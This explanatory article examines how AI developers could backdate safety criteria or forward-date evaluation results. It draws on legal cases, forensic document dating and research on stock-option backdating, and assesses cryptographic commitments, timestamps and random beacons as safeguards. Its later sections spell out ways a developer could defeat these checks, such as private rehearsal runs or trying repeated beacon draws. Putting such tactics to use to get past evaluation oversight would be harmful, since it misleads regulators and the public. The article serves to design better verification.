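# Backdating and forward-dating of AI safety evaluations, and what pre-registration can prevent

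## What it means to misdate a safety evaluation

Backdating a document means giving it an earlier date than the one on which its author made or signed it. Forward-dating, or postdating, means giving it a later one. Both practices are old and occur mostly in contracts, taxes, insurance and share options, where a date can decide who owes what. They matter for artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable AI models test those models for dangerous abilities and judge the results against limits the companies wrote themselves. Such a limit restrains a company only if the company set it before seeing the result. Anyone who can change a date can make a limit written to fit the result look as if it came first.

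Misdating a safety evaluation is a form of retrofitting, which means fitting a safety criterion, or the interpretation of it, to a result already known and presenting that criterion or interpretation as if it had come first. Other forms of retrofitting are more common on the public record.

### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for, which results would call for action, and what it will then do. The research group METR introduced the concept in 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most such risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law (Bengio, Clare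 and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

Nine of the twelve policies use thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer must act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. For a model that reaches Critical, this duty begins during development.

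To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, developers run evaluations, which are sets of tasks or questions with a scoring method. They also need a criterion, a rule for which results are acceptable and what happens if a result is not. The criterion is often the weakest part. For example, somebody has to decide which score on which test amounts to "meaningful help to a novice." Anthropic concedes in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. There may be good reasons for that, since tests go out of date quickly. But a criterion that nobody wrote down in advance has no date, true or false, so one cannot even ask whether it came before the result.

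Developers report the results of safety evaluations in a system card, a document that accompanies a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026 on its cover, is typical in that it describes evaluations the company ran before deployment. Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover its models together. These come out every three to six months, on a schedule that doesn't depend on releases.

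Pre-registration means recording a test plan and its decision rule with a third party, or in public, before the results are known. It comes from medicine and psychology, and AI developers have barely taken it up. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". He registered his own study on the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research plans, then realised that one set of registered questions did not test a safety property. He added a replacement in an addendum, kept the original questions as a control, and told readers about both. He froze the design of a further experiment before collecting data but did not register it, and he labelled that experiment exploratory.

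Calls for more pre-registration have begun to appear. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting standard, includes a checklist item that asks whether a test was registered publicly, or in an equivalent timestamped form, before it was built, so that nobody retrofits explanations after the results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the decision criteria before any deployment decision, for much the same reason.

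### When a false-looking date is honest

A document can honestly carry a date other than the day it was signed. On the legal commentary site JD Supra, a lawyer describes a client whose lender wired $1 million before any paperwork existed. The lawyer later wrote a promissory note and dated it to the day of the transfer. This was legal because the note recorded an oral agreement to repay that the two sides had already made. Many contracts do the same with the words "as of" followed by the date the parties want the contract to take effect, which can be before or after the day they sign.

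The law firm Perkins Coie compares two contracts that use an earlier effective date. In one, a buyer and seller sign a purchase on 4 April "effective as of" 31 March, because an accounting period closed that day and the buyer takes the gains and losses from then on. That date reflects what they agreed. In the other, the contract is "effective as of" 31 December although the parties reached no agreement until January, so it dates the agreement to a year when there was none, perhaps to gain a tax benefit. Fredrikson, another law firm, judges backdating by its purpose and effect, and considers it improper when the event really happened later and somebody profits from the earlier date.

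A Canadian disciplinary case, *Re Rovet*, comes closest in structure to the problem with AI evaluations. According to HR Insider, a company facing a union drive hired extra employees who opposed the union, but only after existing staff had applied to unionise, which was too late for the newcomers to take part. The company and its solicitor therefore backdated the new contracts to before the application. The Law Society of Upper Canada's discipline committee found that they meant to mislead a third party, and it suspended the solicitor for twelve months. Whether the new employees could take part depended on whether they were hired before the application, and the people who gained from an earlier hiring date controlled the hiring paperwork.

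Forward-dating can also be legitimate or fraudulent. A tax office may put a later date on a refund letter because the payment goes out after the letter does. A policyholder commits fraud by putting a later date on a loss so that it seems to have happened after the insurance began.

AI developers use honest dates of this kind too. Each of Anthropic's risk reports describes the company's models as of a "coverage date", which may be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced the rule in July 2026 so that its staff would not have to add very recent changes to a report at short notice. Nobody is misled, because readers can see both dates. The company has also promised to publish any new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, and to record what changed. Without that promise, a criterion could take effect before any outsider had seen it.

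One kind of backdating that is honest in contract law does not carry over to safety evaluations. Adams Drafting's *Some Kinds of Backdating May Be Permissible* quotes a passage from the Wisconsin state bar's website defending backdating that "memorializes" an earlier agreement. Under this view, parties who clearly agree on 31 December and sign on 3 January may date the contract as of 31 December. Both parties were there and know what they agreed. If a developer's staff settle on a safety limit in a meeting, run the test, and then write the limit down under the date of the meeting, they may also be telling the truth. But the people the limit is supposed to reassure were not in the meeting, and to them the document looks the same as a fabricated one.

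### The dates in a release

A model release involves at least eight dates. In the order that a careful developer would want, they are:

1. the developer writes the criterion;
2. it publishes the criterion;
3. it freezes a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, for testing;
4. it runs the test;
5. its staff learn the result;
6. its leaders decide whether to release;
7. it publishes the report;
8. it releases the model.

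Releases do not always follow this order, and not always for sinister reasons. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a model card (its name for a system card), so the eighth event came before the seventh. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers had since asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, which suggests that even the release date was open to argument. The decision to release a model can also come too early. In 2024, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party for GPT-4o before it had begun testing the model, and one person familiar with the matter told the Sun Journal that the company planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

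The checkpoint's date is easy to overlook. A result describes the version that the developer tested, so if training continues after that version is frozen, a correctly dated result can describe a model that nobody will use.

### The claim and two ways to fake it

Two of these moments carry the weight. Let *c* be the time at which the developer fixed the criterion in the form it now relies on, and *r* the time at which anyone able to influence the criterion first knew the result. A developer that reports a model as having met a criterion set in advance is claiming that

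*c* < *r*.

Outsiders see only the recorded times, *c\** on the policy and *r\** on the test log, and can check only that *c\** < *r\**. If the developer actually wrote the criterion after the result, so that *c* > *r*, it can make the order look right in two ways. It can backdate the criterion to a time *c\** earlier than *r*, or it can leave the criterion's date alone and forward-date the result to a time *r\** later than *c*. Either way, the false date must differ from the true one by more than *c* − *r*.

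Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that solves more than 10 of 50 hazardous tasks (20%). On 3 March it tests a model, which solves 12 (24%), so the developer must hold the model back to keep its promise.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 3 March. If somebody writes a new policy on 5 March with a limit of 30%, or 15 tasks, and dates it 20 February, they have backdated the policy, and the model appears to have passed a limit that was in place more than a week before the test. If the developer instead changes the limit to 30% on 10 March and dates the change correctly, but logs the 3 March test run as a run of 20 March, it has forward-dated the test.

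| | New limit written (*c*) | New limit dated (*c\**) | Result known (*r*) | Result logged (*r\**) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdating | 5 March | 20 February | 3 March | 3 March |
| Forward-dating | 10 March | 10 March | 3 March | 20 March |

Forward-dating is probably harder for an outsider to notice than backdating, because other people have copies of a published policy, whereas test logs usually sit on the developer's own servers. But a forward-dated log entry is more likely to conflict with other dates. If the developer had released the model on 15 March, an entry for 20 March would expose the false date.

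To rule out both backdating and forward-dating, a developer needs evidence that the criterion existed by some moment and that nobody knew the result until after that moment. A hash commitment, a published fingerprint of a file that does not reveal its contents, can show that the criterion existed by a given day, but it cannot show when an engineer first saw a score.

A further difficulty with *r* is that people tend to learn a result in pieces. If an earlier checkpoint had solved 11 of the 50 tasks in February, the staff would have had a fair idea of the March result. A limit of 30% written on 1 March would satisfy *c* < *r* for the official test, with every date correct, but partial knowledge of the result would still have influenced it.

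### Four kinds of retrofitting

The kind of misdating just described involves a false date on the criterion or the result. The same developer could get its model past the limit in three other ways without writing a false date.

A company could silently edit its policy, for example by changing a figure from 20% to 30% on the policy's web page without updating the date at the top. The date was correct for the original text but now stands above a sentence written weeks later. The closest real case may be OpenAI's framework update of April 2025, which no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular use). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", as Fortune (2025) reported. But OpenAI had published the update as a new version, and Adler was glad to see it, so calling the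 change "silent" would be too strong.

The developer could also change the criterion openly. On 10 March it announces a limit of 30%, effective that day, and two days later it releases the model. Every date is correct. This becomes retrofitting if the developer then describes the model as within its safety limits without disclosing that the model broke the limit in force when it was tested. Open revision is common and need not follow an awkward result. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic at first committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic publicly rewrote that policy in February 2026.

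The developer could also keep the criterion word for word but interpret it differently. It might look again at the 12 solved tasks and decide that two were never hazardous. If it counts those two as unsolved, the score falls to 10 out of 50, exactly 20%, which is not *more than* 20%, and the model passes. If it drops them from the test, the score is 10 out of 48, or 20.8%, and the model fails. The promise did not cover this choice because nobody had thought of it.

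Disputes over how to read a safety framework have already become public. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and with it California's law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards in question applied only to models that also showed long-range autonomy. Two outside commentators, including Adler, found the wording unambiguous. Before the release, nobody had the authority to settle what it meant.

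### Whether it has happened

As of December 2026, no AI developer appears on the public record to have falsified the date of a safety evaluation or of the criterion behind it. None of the known accusations involves a false date. The Midas Project tracks changes to and violations of AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sorts the group's recent findings on OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic into rules evaded, rules ignored and rules changed. The group's September 2026 complaint against OpenAI, covered in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), concerned risk assessments that the company had promised but not published.

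It is hard to say how reassuring this is, because watchdogs work mainly from published documents, and a forward-dated test log would never appear in one. Still, a developer that can openly change or reinterpret its policy with few consequences has little reason to risk forging a date. The case for worrying about false dates in AI evaluation therefore rests on other fields, where people have backdated employment contracts and stock options when the order of two events was worth money and they kept the records themselves. Both conditions now hold for AI developers. If laws like California's attach real penalties to breaking a published framework, openly changing or reinterpreting a policy will become riskier, and forging a date will become relatively more attractive.

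## How false dates are detected

Examiners can rarely recover the true date of a falsely dated document, but they can often establish the earliest or latest date it could have. They usually detect backdating by finding something in the document that did not yet exist on its stated date, which shows that the document is newer. Forward-dating makes a document seem newer than it is, so examiners usually look for a copy or mention of it from before the stated date. The evidence may be physical, digital or statistical.

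### Ink and paper

On a signed document, the most dependable physical evidence is the composition of the ink. If a pen maker first used a certain dye in 2004, nobody can have signed with it in 2001. Examiners therefore compare a suspect ink with dated samples of known inks. The US Secret Service keeps a library of more than 15,000 samples, the oldest from the 1920s. But manufacturers keep most formula changes secret, and *Minimum requirements for application of ink dating methods based on solvent analysis* (Weyermann, Almog and colleagues, 2011) found that only the Secret Service and the Bavarian police had reported having large collections.

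From the mid-1970s, some US manufacturers added a chemical tag to their ink and changed it every year, but the scheme covered only part of the market. A forensic laboratory's page, *Ink dating expert witness*, describes tags made of rare-earth metals. Detecting them takes scarce and expensive equipment, and examiners now almost never use them. Even a perfect tag shows only the earliest date a document could have been written. Ink is thought not to age inside the pen, so somebody who has kept a pen from 2001 can use it today to sign a contract falsely dated 2001.

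Ink does age once it is on paper, and in principle that could catch the old pen. Most ballpoint inks contain the solvent phenoxyethanol, which evaporates quickly at first and then slowly. An examiner takes two samples from the same line of writing, heats one to drive off solvent, and compares the amounts left in the unheated sample (*PE*ₙ) and the heated one (*PE*ₕ):

*R* = 100 × (*PE*ₙ − *PE*ₕ) / *PE*ₙ

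Fresh ink has more solvent left to lose, so its *R* is higher. One published rule classifies ink with an *R* of 50% or more as less than 150 days old. Koenig and Weyermann (2017), in *Ink dating part II*, tested this rule on 25 ballpoint inks at ages from 4 to 304 days. It identified only 30% of the samples that were less than 150 days old, and it misclassified 5% of the older samples as young, including some that were 274 days old. Raising the limit to 60% removed these errors but reduced the share of young samples identified to 9%. The researchers explained that they chose 60% after looking at the same samples, so the new limit may do worse on other inks.

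Storage can also distort the results. Cold slows the drying, and solvent from a fresh signature can seep into an older one on the next sheet in a pile, making it look newer. Solvent levels stop falling after two years at most, according to *The Use of Crystal Violet Degradation Products for Ballpoint Pen Ink Manuscript Dating*, so later tests can't distinguish a three-year-old signature from a ten-year-old one. Secret Service chemists LaPorte, Stoker and colleagues (2007) wrote in *The Analysis of 2-Phenoxyethanol for the Dating of Documents* that the use of tags, ingredients and ink libraries was generally accepted, and that they considered solvent measurements more challenging.

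The order in which two marks were made sometimes matters more than the age of either. If a pen stroke crosses a printed line or a fold, examination under a microscope may show which came first. This can help determine whether somebody printed a paragraph above an existing signature. The method works only if the marks cross, and some crossings are consistent with either order.

### The Calibri case

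Printed text can also contain an anachronism, and the best-known example comes from Pakistan. In 2017, investigators reporting to the Supreme Court were trying to establish who owned four London flats. The Panama Papers, a leak of offshore company records, had linked the flats to the family of the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif. His daughter, Maryam Nawaz, produced two declarations dated February 2006 stating that she was only a trustee of the companies that owned the flats. A British document examiner, Robert Radley, identified the typeface as Calibri. According to the newspaper Dawn, he reported that Calibri was not commercially available before 31 January 2007 and that neither declaration was correctly dated. Sharif called the investigators' report "a pack of lies" (ICIJ, *Pakistan's PM Facing Supreme Court Over Panama Papers*, 2017).

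The word "commercially" weakened the argument, because Microsoft had included Calibri in a test version of Windows as early as August 2004. Thomas Phinney, a font specialist, told Dawn that the declarations could technically be authentic but that anyone who said so had "considerable explaining to do". Lucas de Groot, who designed the typeface, was more doubtful. In Dawn's *We asked the creator of Calibri font to weigh in on the JIT debate*, he suggested a test: anyone who liked Calibri enough to use it in 2006 should have printed other documents in it that year, and other people should now have some of them.

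A trial court convicted Maryam Nawaz in July 2018, and the Islamabad High Court acquitted her in 2022. Business Recorder's *Detailed verdict on appeals against conviction* reports that the judges rejected the font evidence because they did not accept Radley as an expert on the question and because he had conceded in cross-examination that a few people did have the font in 2006. They also found that the prosecution had failed to prove who owned the flats. The acquittal therefore leaves open when the declarations were typed, but it shows that an anachronism is conclusive only if nobody could have had the item at the time, so proving that it was not yet on sale is not enough.

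### Files, clocks and other people's copies

Safety policies and test results seldom exist on paper, so an examiner would mostly look at files. A computer records when a file was created and last changed, and programs often embed further dates inside it. These dates usually come from the computer's clock, which its owner can set to any day, and simple tools can change the dates afterwards.

Dates in version control can also be falsified. Git, which most programmers use to track changes to their code and documents, stores two dates with every change, and the author can choose both. Each entry also contains a hash of the one before it, so nobody can insert an entry into the middle of a history without altering every later hash. Other people can detect the alteration only if one of them has a copy of the original, so a person with the sole copy can rebuild the entire history with whatever dates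 they like.

Inconsistencies usually expose a forger. In *COPA v Wright*, the Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), an industry group, went to court in London to establish that Craig Wright, a computer scientist, was not Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. Wright had supported his claim with documents presented as dating from around the time of Bitcoin's invention. The judge found that he had committed forgery "on a grand scale" (Wortley, *COPA v Wright*, 2024). The High Court's *Findings Regarding COPA's Pleaded Forgery Allegations* (2024) is 150 pages long.

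The court's findings set out COPA's reasons for each allegation, and websites have reprinted extracts. One of Wright's files was dated 2007 but was made with a version of an editing component from a May 2020 Windows update, according to HackerNoon's *How Forensic Experts Exposed Dr Wright's Alleged Document Forgery*. COPA's expert also recovered a deleted copy of the disk image that had held the file. The copy did not contain the file on 17 September 2023, so somebody had added it within the next two days, with the computer's clock set back to 2007. Another document, supposedly from 2008, contained text from an article published in 2012. Somebody had deleted five references too recent for 2008 but left four of them in the body text, according to HackerNoon's *COPA Presents Evidence of Forgery in Wright's Bitcoin Network Theory Doc*.

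These were careless mistakes. A forger who used an old computer with old software and kept it offline would make fewer of them, so a file without inconsistencies may still have a false date.

Copies and records held by other people are much better evidence, because a forger can't alter them. An email normally leaves copies with the sender and recipient, and entries in the logs of the servers between them. Wright told the court under oath about emails that supported his account, but the judge found that he had recently forged them, and could list the genuine emails sent on 2 December 2019 for comparison, according to *Court Reveals Wright's 2024 MYOB Email Was Manipulated to Support False Claims*. De Groot's suggestion about other Calibri documents from 2006 relied on the same idea.

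The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves copies of public web pages and dates them by its own clock, so a saved copy of a safety policy shows that the policy was public by that day. A missing copy doesn't show that the policy wasn't public, because the archive may not have visited the page, and it doesn't save internal documents. Server logs are only as trustworthy as the people who run the server. A cloud provider's log of a customer's activity is outside evidence, but the customer's administrators can edit the log it keeps itself. Outside records also have limits, because companies routinely delete old logs and a copy shows only that the document existed by the time somebody copied it. People can deliberately create the same kind of evidence with a trusted timestamp, in which an outside service attests to when it received a file's hash.

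### Backdated stock options

Statistics can reveal false dates that no single document would. The best example is the backdating of stock options by American companies, which economists detected from public data.

A stock option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Companies usually set that price at the market price on the day of the grant, partly because accounting rules once let them record no expense for options priced this way. If the share price was $20 in May and $26 in June, backdating a June option to May lets an executive buy shares for $6 less than they are worth in June. Until 2002, executives could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a grant, so they had plenty of time to look back for a low price.

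The first sign of backdated stock options came from *Good Timing* (Yermack, 1997), which studied 620 option awards to the chief executives of large American companies between 1992 and 1994. On average, the companies' shares beat the market by more than 2% over the 50 trading days after the award. Yermack concluded that executives knew good news was coming and arranged to receive options shortly before it, which would mean that the award dates were true.

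In *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, Lie (2004) studied a larger sample of 5,977 awards from 1992 to 2002. He separated unscheduled awards from scheduled ones, which fell on roughly the same date every year and so left little room to choose a day. He calculated "abnormal" returns, the part of a share's return that general market movements do not explain. For unscheduled awards, these totalled about −3% over the 30 trading days before the award, +2% over the next ten days and almost another +2% over the twenty after that. For scheduled awards, the fall and the rise were each only about 1%.

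Inside knowledge of a company could explain that pattern. But Lie found that the part of the return due to general market movements was also unusually low before the awards and unusually high afterwards. A chief executive may know that next month's earnings will be good, but is unlikely to know that the whole stock market is about to turn. Lie concluded that, unless executives could forecast the market extraordinarily well, somebody had chosen at least some of the award dates after the fact. He cautioned that his method worked on awards in aggregate and might be useless for identifying particular companies.

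The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then made a test possible. It led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to require executives to report option grants within two business days, starting on 29 August 2002. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, reasoned that this deadline should greatly affect executives who pick grant dates by looking back, but not those who can predict the share price. They compared chief executives' unscheduled grants from before and after the rule, then sorted the later grants by how quickly they were reported to the SEC.

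| Unscheduled grants | Number | Abnormal return, 30 trading days up to the grant | Abnormal return, 30 trading days after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger companies, before the rule (from January 2000) | 1,647 | −5.61% | +3.67% |
| Larger companies, after the rule (to November 2004) | 1,578 | −1.03% | +0.99% |
| All companies after the rule, filed within one trading day | 670 | −0.35% | +0.27% |
| … filed after two trading days | 1,857 | −1.18% | +1.85% |
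| … filed after three trading days | 546 | −1.81% | +2.57% |
| … filed later still | 663 | −3.14% | +7.31% |

The average abnormal return at the larger companies on the day after the grant fell from 1.26% to 0.27%. Returns were statistically indistinguishable from zero for grants filed within one trading day, but the old pattern was as strong as before for those filed latest. Heron and Lie attributed most, and perhaps all, of the earlier pattern to backdating. The new rule had greatly reduced the practice but not ended it, since about a fifth of the grants still missed the deadline.

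Their later paper estimated how common backdating had been. Suppose a fraction *p* of grants have manipulated dates, and that in all of these the share does better in the month after the grant than in the month before. Among the honest grants, the share should do better afterwards about half the time and worse the other half. The fraction *q* of all grants in which the share did worse afterwards is then ½(1 − *p*), which gives

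*p* = 1 − 2*q*.

Heron and Lie (2009) applied this formula in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated or Manipulated?* to 39,888 grants made from 1996 to 2005. The share did worse after the grant than before it in about 43% of cases, so an estimated 13.6% of the grants had manipulated dates. For unscheduled grants priced at the market price, the estimate fell from 23.0% before the two-day rule to 10.0% after it. After the rule, it was 7.0% for grants filed on time and 19.9% for those filed late. About 29% of the 7,774 companies had manipulated at least one grant.

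Heron and Lie's formula assumes that honest grant dates are unrelated to share prices. A group of economic consultants, Comolli, Jovanovic and colleagues, compared that benchmark to picking the winning number in a lottery. The objection is fair because a company might honestly prefer to grant options after its share price has fallen. But such a company would presumably do so whether it filed early or late, and the formula gives an estimate of only 0.3% for grants filed within a day, when backdating was barely possible, so honest habits of this sort can't account for much of the pattern.

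Executives could also forward-date grants, according to the researchers Narayanan and Seyhun, whose work is described in the University of Michigan's *Executives continue to play dating games with stock options*. If the share price was falling when the board made its decision, a manager could wait to see whether it fell further and then report a later day with a lower price as the grant date. The two researchers estimated that reporting a grant of a million options 30 days late could add about $1.2 million to its value.

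Only investigators with access to company records could find out who had backdated stock options. The SEC alleged in 2003 that an administrator at the software company Peregrine Systems had retroactively chosen the day with the lowest share price between quarterly board meetings as the grant date. At Mercury Interactive, another software company, investigators identified 49 backdated grants. By March 2007, 257 companies had announced internal reviews or come under federal investigation.

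### The traces of a test run

An AI evaluation leaves a good many traces, but the developer holds most of them.

| Trace | What it can show | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs from the computing cluster | When a test ran | The developer, and its cloud provider if it rents the machines |
| Hash of the checkpoint | Which version of the model the developer tested | The developer, and any evaluator who received the file |
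| Version of the benchmark | The earliest day on which the test could have run | Whoever maintains the benchmark, often publicly |
| Access logs of outside evaluators | When they queried the model | The evaluators and the developer |
| Emails and chat messages | When staff discussed a result or drafted a limit | The developer, and any outside recipients |
| Release date | The latest day for a test before release | Everyone |

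In the earlier example, a developer's model failed its limit on 3 March. If somebody wrote the looser limit on 5 March and backdated it to 20 February, an inspector with access to the company's systems would look for the earliest copy or mention of it. The February date would be hard to defend if the first draft turned up in an email of 5 March and nobody had received a copy in February. It would be harder still to defend if the policy referred to a version of the benchmark that came out in March. As with Calibri, though, the inspector would have to rule out early access, because developers may well see a benchmark before it is published.

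If the developer instead forward-dated the test to 20 March, the cluster's job logs or the cloud provider's bills might still record the work done on 3 March. The checkpoint's hash contains no date, but it could tie the two records to the same version of the model. The developer could avoid this mismatch by running the test again on 20 March. Every record of the second run would be genuine, and none would show the first. To discover that staff already knew the result, the inspector would need all the job logs for that checkpoint, not a selection made by the developer. An outside evaluator's logs wouldn't be enough, because they cover only its own sessions.

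Members of the public can do very little of this checking beyond looking up release dates, public benchmark versions and archived copies of published policies. An outside evaluator may know more but typically works under a confidentiality agreement, and a cloud provider is unlikely to hand over a customer's records voluntarily. Other checks require the developer's consent or legal powers such as a subpoena. Wright's disk image came to light because he was in litigation, and the SEC could investigate Peregrine and Mercury because it regulates public companies. Even an inspector with full access could examine the developer's logs only if the developer had kept them.

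Statistical detection doesn't require anyone's permission, and economists used it to study stock options. Someone could similarly collect published evaluation results and check whether an improbable number fall just inside the limit. But developers can also end up just inside it for honest reasons, such as adding safeguards until a model passes. A developer also usually decides which of its models' scores to publish, whereas Lie could compare grant dates with share prices, which the market sets in public every day.

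There are also too few model releases for an analyst to detect manipulation at the rate Heron and Lie found, 13.6%. The standard error of their estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. It is about half a percentage point with their 39,888 grants, but would be about 22 percentage points with 20 releases. An analyst would need more than 200 releases for a rate of 13.6% to be two standard errors above zero, and a developer that released ten models a year would take over two decades to produce them.

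## What cryptographic timestamps prove

The investigations described so far begin only once somebody is suspicious. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its dates can create evidence in advance by publishing a hash of its test plan before it runs the test. This is easy to do and gives close to conclusive evidence that a criterion was not backdated. A timestamp is much weaker evidence against forward-dating a result, because a developer can keep a file for weeks before timestamping it.

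### Committing to a secret plan

Take again the developer that promises not to release a model that solves more than 10 of 50 hazardous tasks. It may not want to publish the tasks before the test, since they could help somebody do harm or end up in the model's training data. It can commit to the plan without showing it:

1. The developer writes the plan, including the limit, into a file.
2. It generates a long random number, called a salt, and adds it to the file.
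3. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and publishes those characters.
4. After the test it publishes the file, salt included. Anyone can run the same function and compare the result with the hash published earlier.

The salt, 256 random bits in the file, stops outsiders from guessing the plan behind a hash. Without it, if the developer always words its plans the same way and changes only the limit, a rival could write out all 51 versions, from 0 tasks to 50, hash each one and see which matches. With the salt, there are far too many candidates to try. Cryptographers call this property hiding. The other essential property, binding, means that the developer cannot later produce a different file with the same hash. For SHA-256, the best known general method of finding two files with the same hash needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts,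 or 3 × 10³⁸. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) says commitments can be used to show that a message does not depend on information that came out later, which is what a developer needs to show about a safety criterion.

Anthropic (2026) already publishes commitments in bulk for security flaws that its models find in open-source software. It publishes a hash of each finding before it can safely release the details. On 2 November 2026 its ledger had 7,349 entries. The "date committed" next to each entry comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company says this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. The hash fixes the content of a finding but not its date, so readers have to trust Anthropic's date or find somebody who saved a copy of the ledger.

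Some researchers commit to AI evaluation plans by publishing hashes of them. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists the hashes of five plan files and explains how to recompute them from the project's Git history. A reader can confirm that the plans match those hashes, but Git alone cannot prove when the researchers wrote them.

### Who vouches for the date

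A hash contains no date, so someone else has to attest to when it appeared. The simplest candidate is a timestamping authority, a service that receives a hash, adds the time, signs the two together and sends them back. It never sees the file. Most such services follow the internet standard RFC 3161, *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001), which describes the aim as proof that data "existed before a particular time". The standard also lets an organisation run an authority for its own internal use, but a stamp from a developer's own authority would be weak evidence to anyone outside.

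Even an independent authority might collude with a client. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, asked how to get honest dates from a service that nobody trusts, and their first answer was to link the stamps together. The service numbers its certificates, and the *n*th one reads

*C*ₙ = (*n*, *t*ₙ, *id*ₙ, *y*ₙ; *L*ₙ)

where *t*ₙ is the time, *id*ₙ the client and *y*ₙ the client's hash. The last item, *L*ₙ, repeats the time, client and hash from the previous certificate and adds a hash of that certificate's own *L*. The service also tells each client who came next.

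If a developer bribes the service on 5 March to stamp a new plan as of 20 February, the certificates that followed in February are already in other clients' hands, and none of them contains the plan's hash. The service also can't issue a stamp for 20 March ahead of time, because that stamp would have to include requests that nobody has made yet. A doubter can ask the next client for its certificate, then the one after that, for as long as they like. The conspirators could succeed only by inventing a chain of clients longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

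Haber and Stornetta's second scheme needs no central service. The document's hash feeds a random-number generator that picks *k* other users, and each of them signs the hash with the current time. A forger has to find a document for which the generator picks only accomplices. If a fraction *ε* of users is corrupt, the forger needs *ε*⁻ᵏ attempts on average. With 90% of users corrupt and 500 signatures required, that is still nearly 10²³ attempts.

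Transparency logs apply linking to a public list. The operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the resulting hashes in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. The operator can prove that a plan is one of a million entries by supplying only about 20 hashes. Any change to an old entry changes the root, so anyone who kept an old root can detect it. The operator can still show different lists to different people, but they can discover this by comparing roots.

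A public blockchain removes the need to trust the log's operator. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), a draft internet standard, would record hashes in Bitcoin, which no single authority controls. To change an old entry, a forger would have to redo the computing work behind the block containing it and every later block, while the rest of the network kept adding more. Bitcoin's timestamps can be off by an hour or two, but that hardly matters for a safety limit written days before a test.

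With all these methods, if somebody breaks the hash function, every stamp that relied on it comes into doubt. Haber and Stornetta proposed stamping old certificates again with a newer function before the old one fails.

### Dating a result from both sides

A timestamp at time *T* proves that a file existed by *T*, but not that the file was new then. Haber and Stornetta noted this limit in 1991 and concluded that a timestamp should generally count only as evidence against backdating.

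A stamp from time *T* on the developer's plan shows that the developer wrote it at or before *T*, so *c* ≤ *T*. That latest possible date is enough for the criterion. But to show that *c* < *r*, the developer also needs an earliest possible date for *r*, and a stamp on the test log gives only a latest one. In the forward-dating example, the developer could have an independent authority stamp the looser limit on 10 March and the log of the 3 March test on 20 March. Both stamps would be genuine, but the claimed order would be false.

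What is missing is a moment *B*, later than *T*, before which the result could not have existed. The developer would then have

*c* ≤ *T* < *B* ≤ *r*.

A random beacon can help prove that a file was created after a certain time. The beacon is a public service that releases an unpredictable number at regular intervals; the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one that releases a number every minute. A file that contains a number released on Tuesday cannot date from Monday, because nobody could have predicted the number. If the developer then has the file timestamped on Wednesday, outsiders know that it dates from between the number's release and the timestamp.

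The number has to affect the test itself, because a developer could simply write it at the top of a log of results from 3 March. The number could determine which 50 tasks the model gets from a larger pool. Even then, a developer that had already run the whole pool could look up the model's earlier answers, so the number should also appear in the prompts or set the seed for the model's random choices.

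The plan must also name the beacon value in advance, for example the first one after noon on 20 March. Otherwise the developer could test the model on tasks selected by one value after another and report only the result it preferred. A model that solves 24% of the tasks in a large pool has a 32% chance of solving 10 or fewer in a random 50. With five independent draws, the chance of at least one score that low is 85%.

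Timestamps and beacon values don't show when somebody first learned the result. A developer could run a private rehearsal on 3 March, see a score of 24%, commit to a limit of 30% on 10 March, and run the official test with a beacon value on 20 March. If the model's true rate is 24%, it has an 88% chance of passing. The beacon value proves that the official run took place no earlier than 20 March, and the record of that run is accurate. But the developer had in effect learned the result from the rehearsal, so for practical purposes *r* was 3 March.

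*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) has an example of each situation. In one series of tests, the researchers committed their decision rules 18 seconds before launching the run, and the run's log contains the identifier of that version of the rules. Because the identifier is a hash, the log must be newer than the rules. In an earlier series, they drafted the rules while the run was under way but, they say, before reading any of the output. They disclosed this, and their claim may well be true, but no timestamp could confirm that they hadn't read the output.

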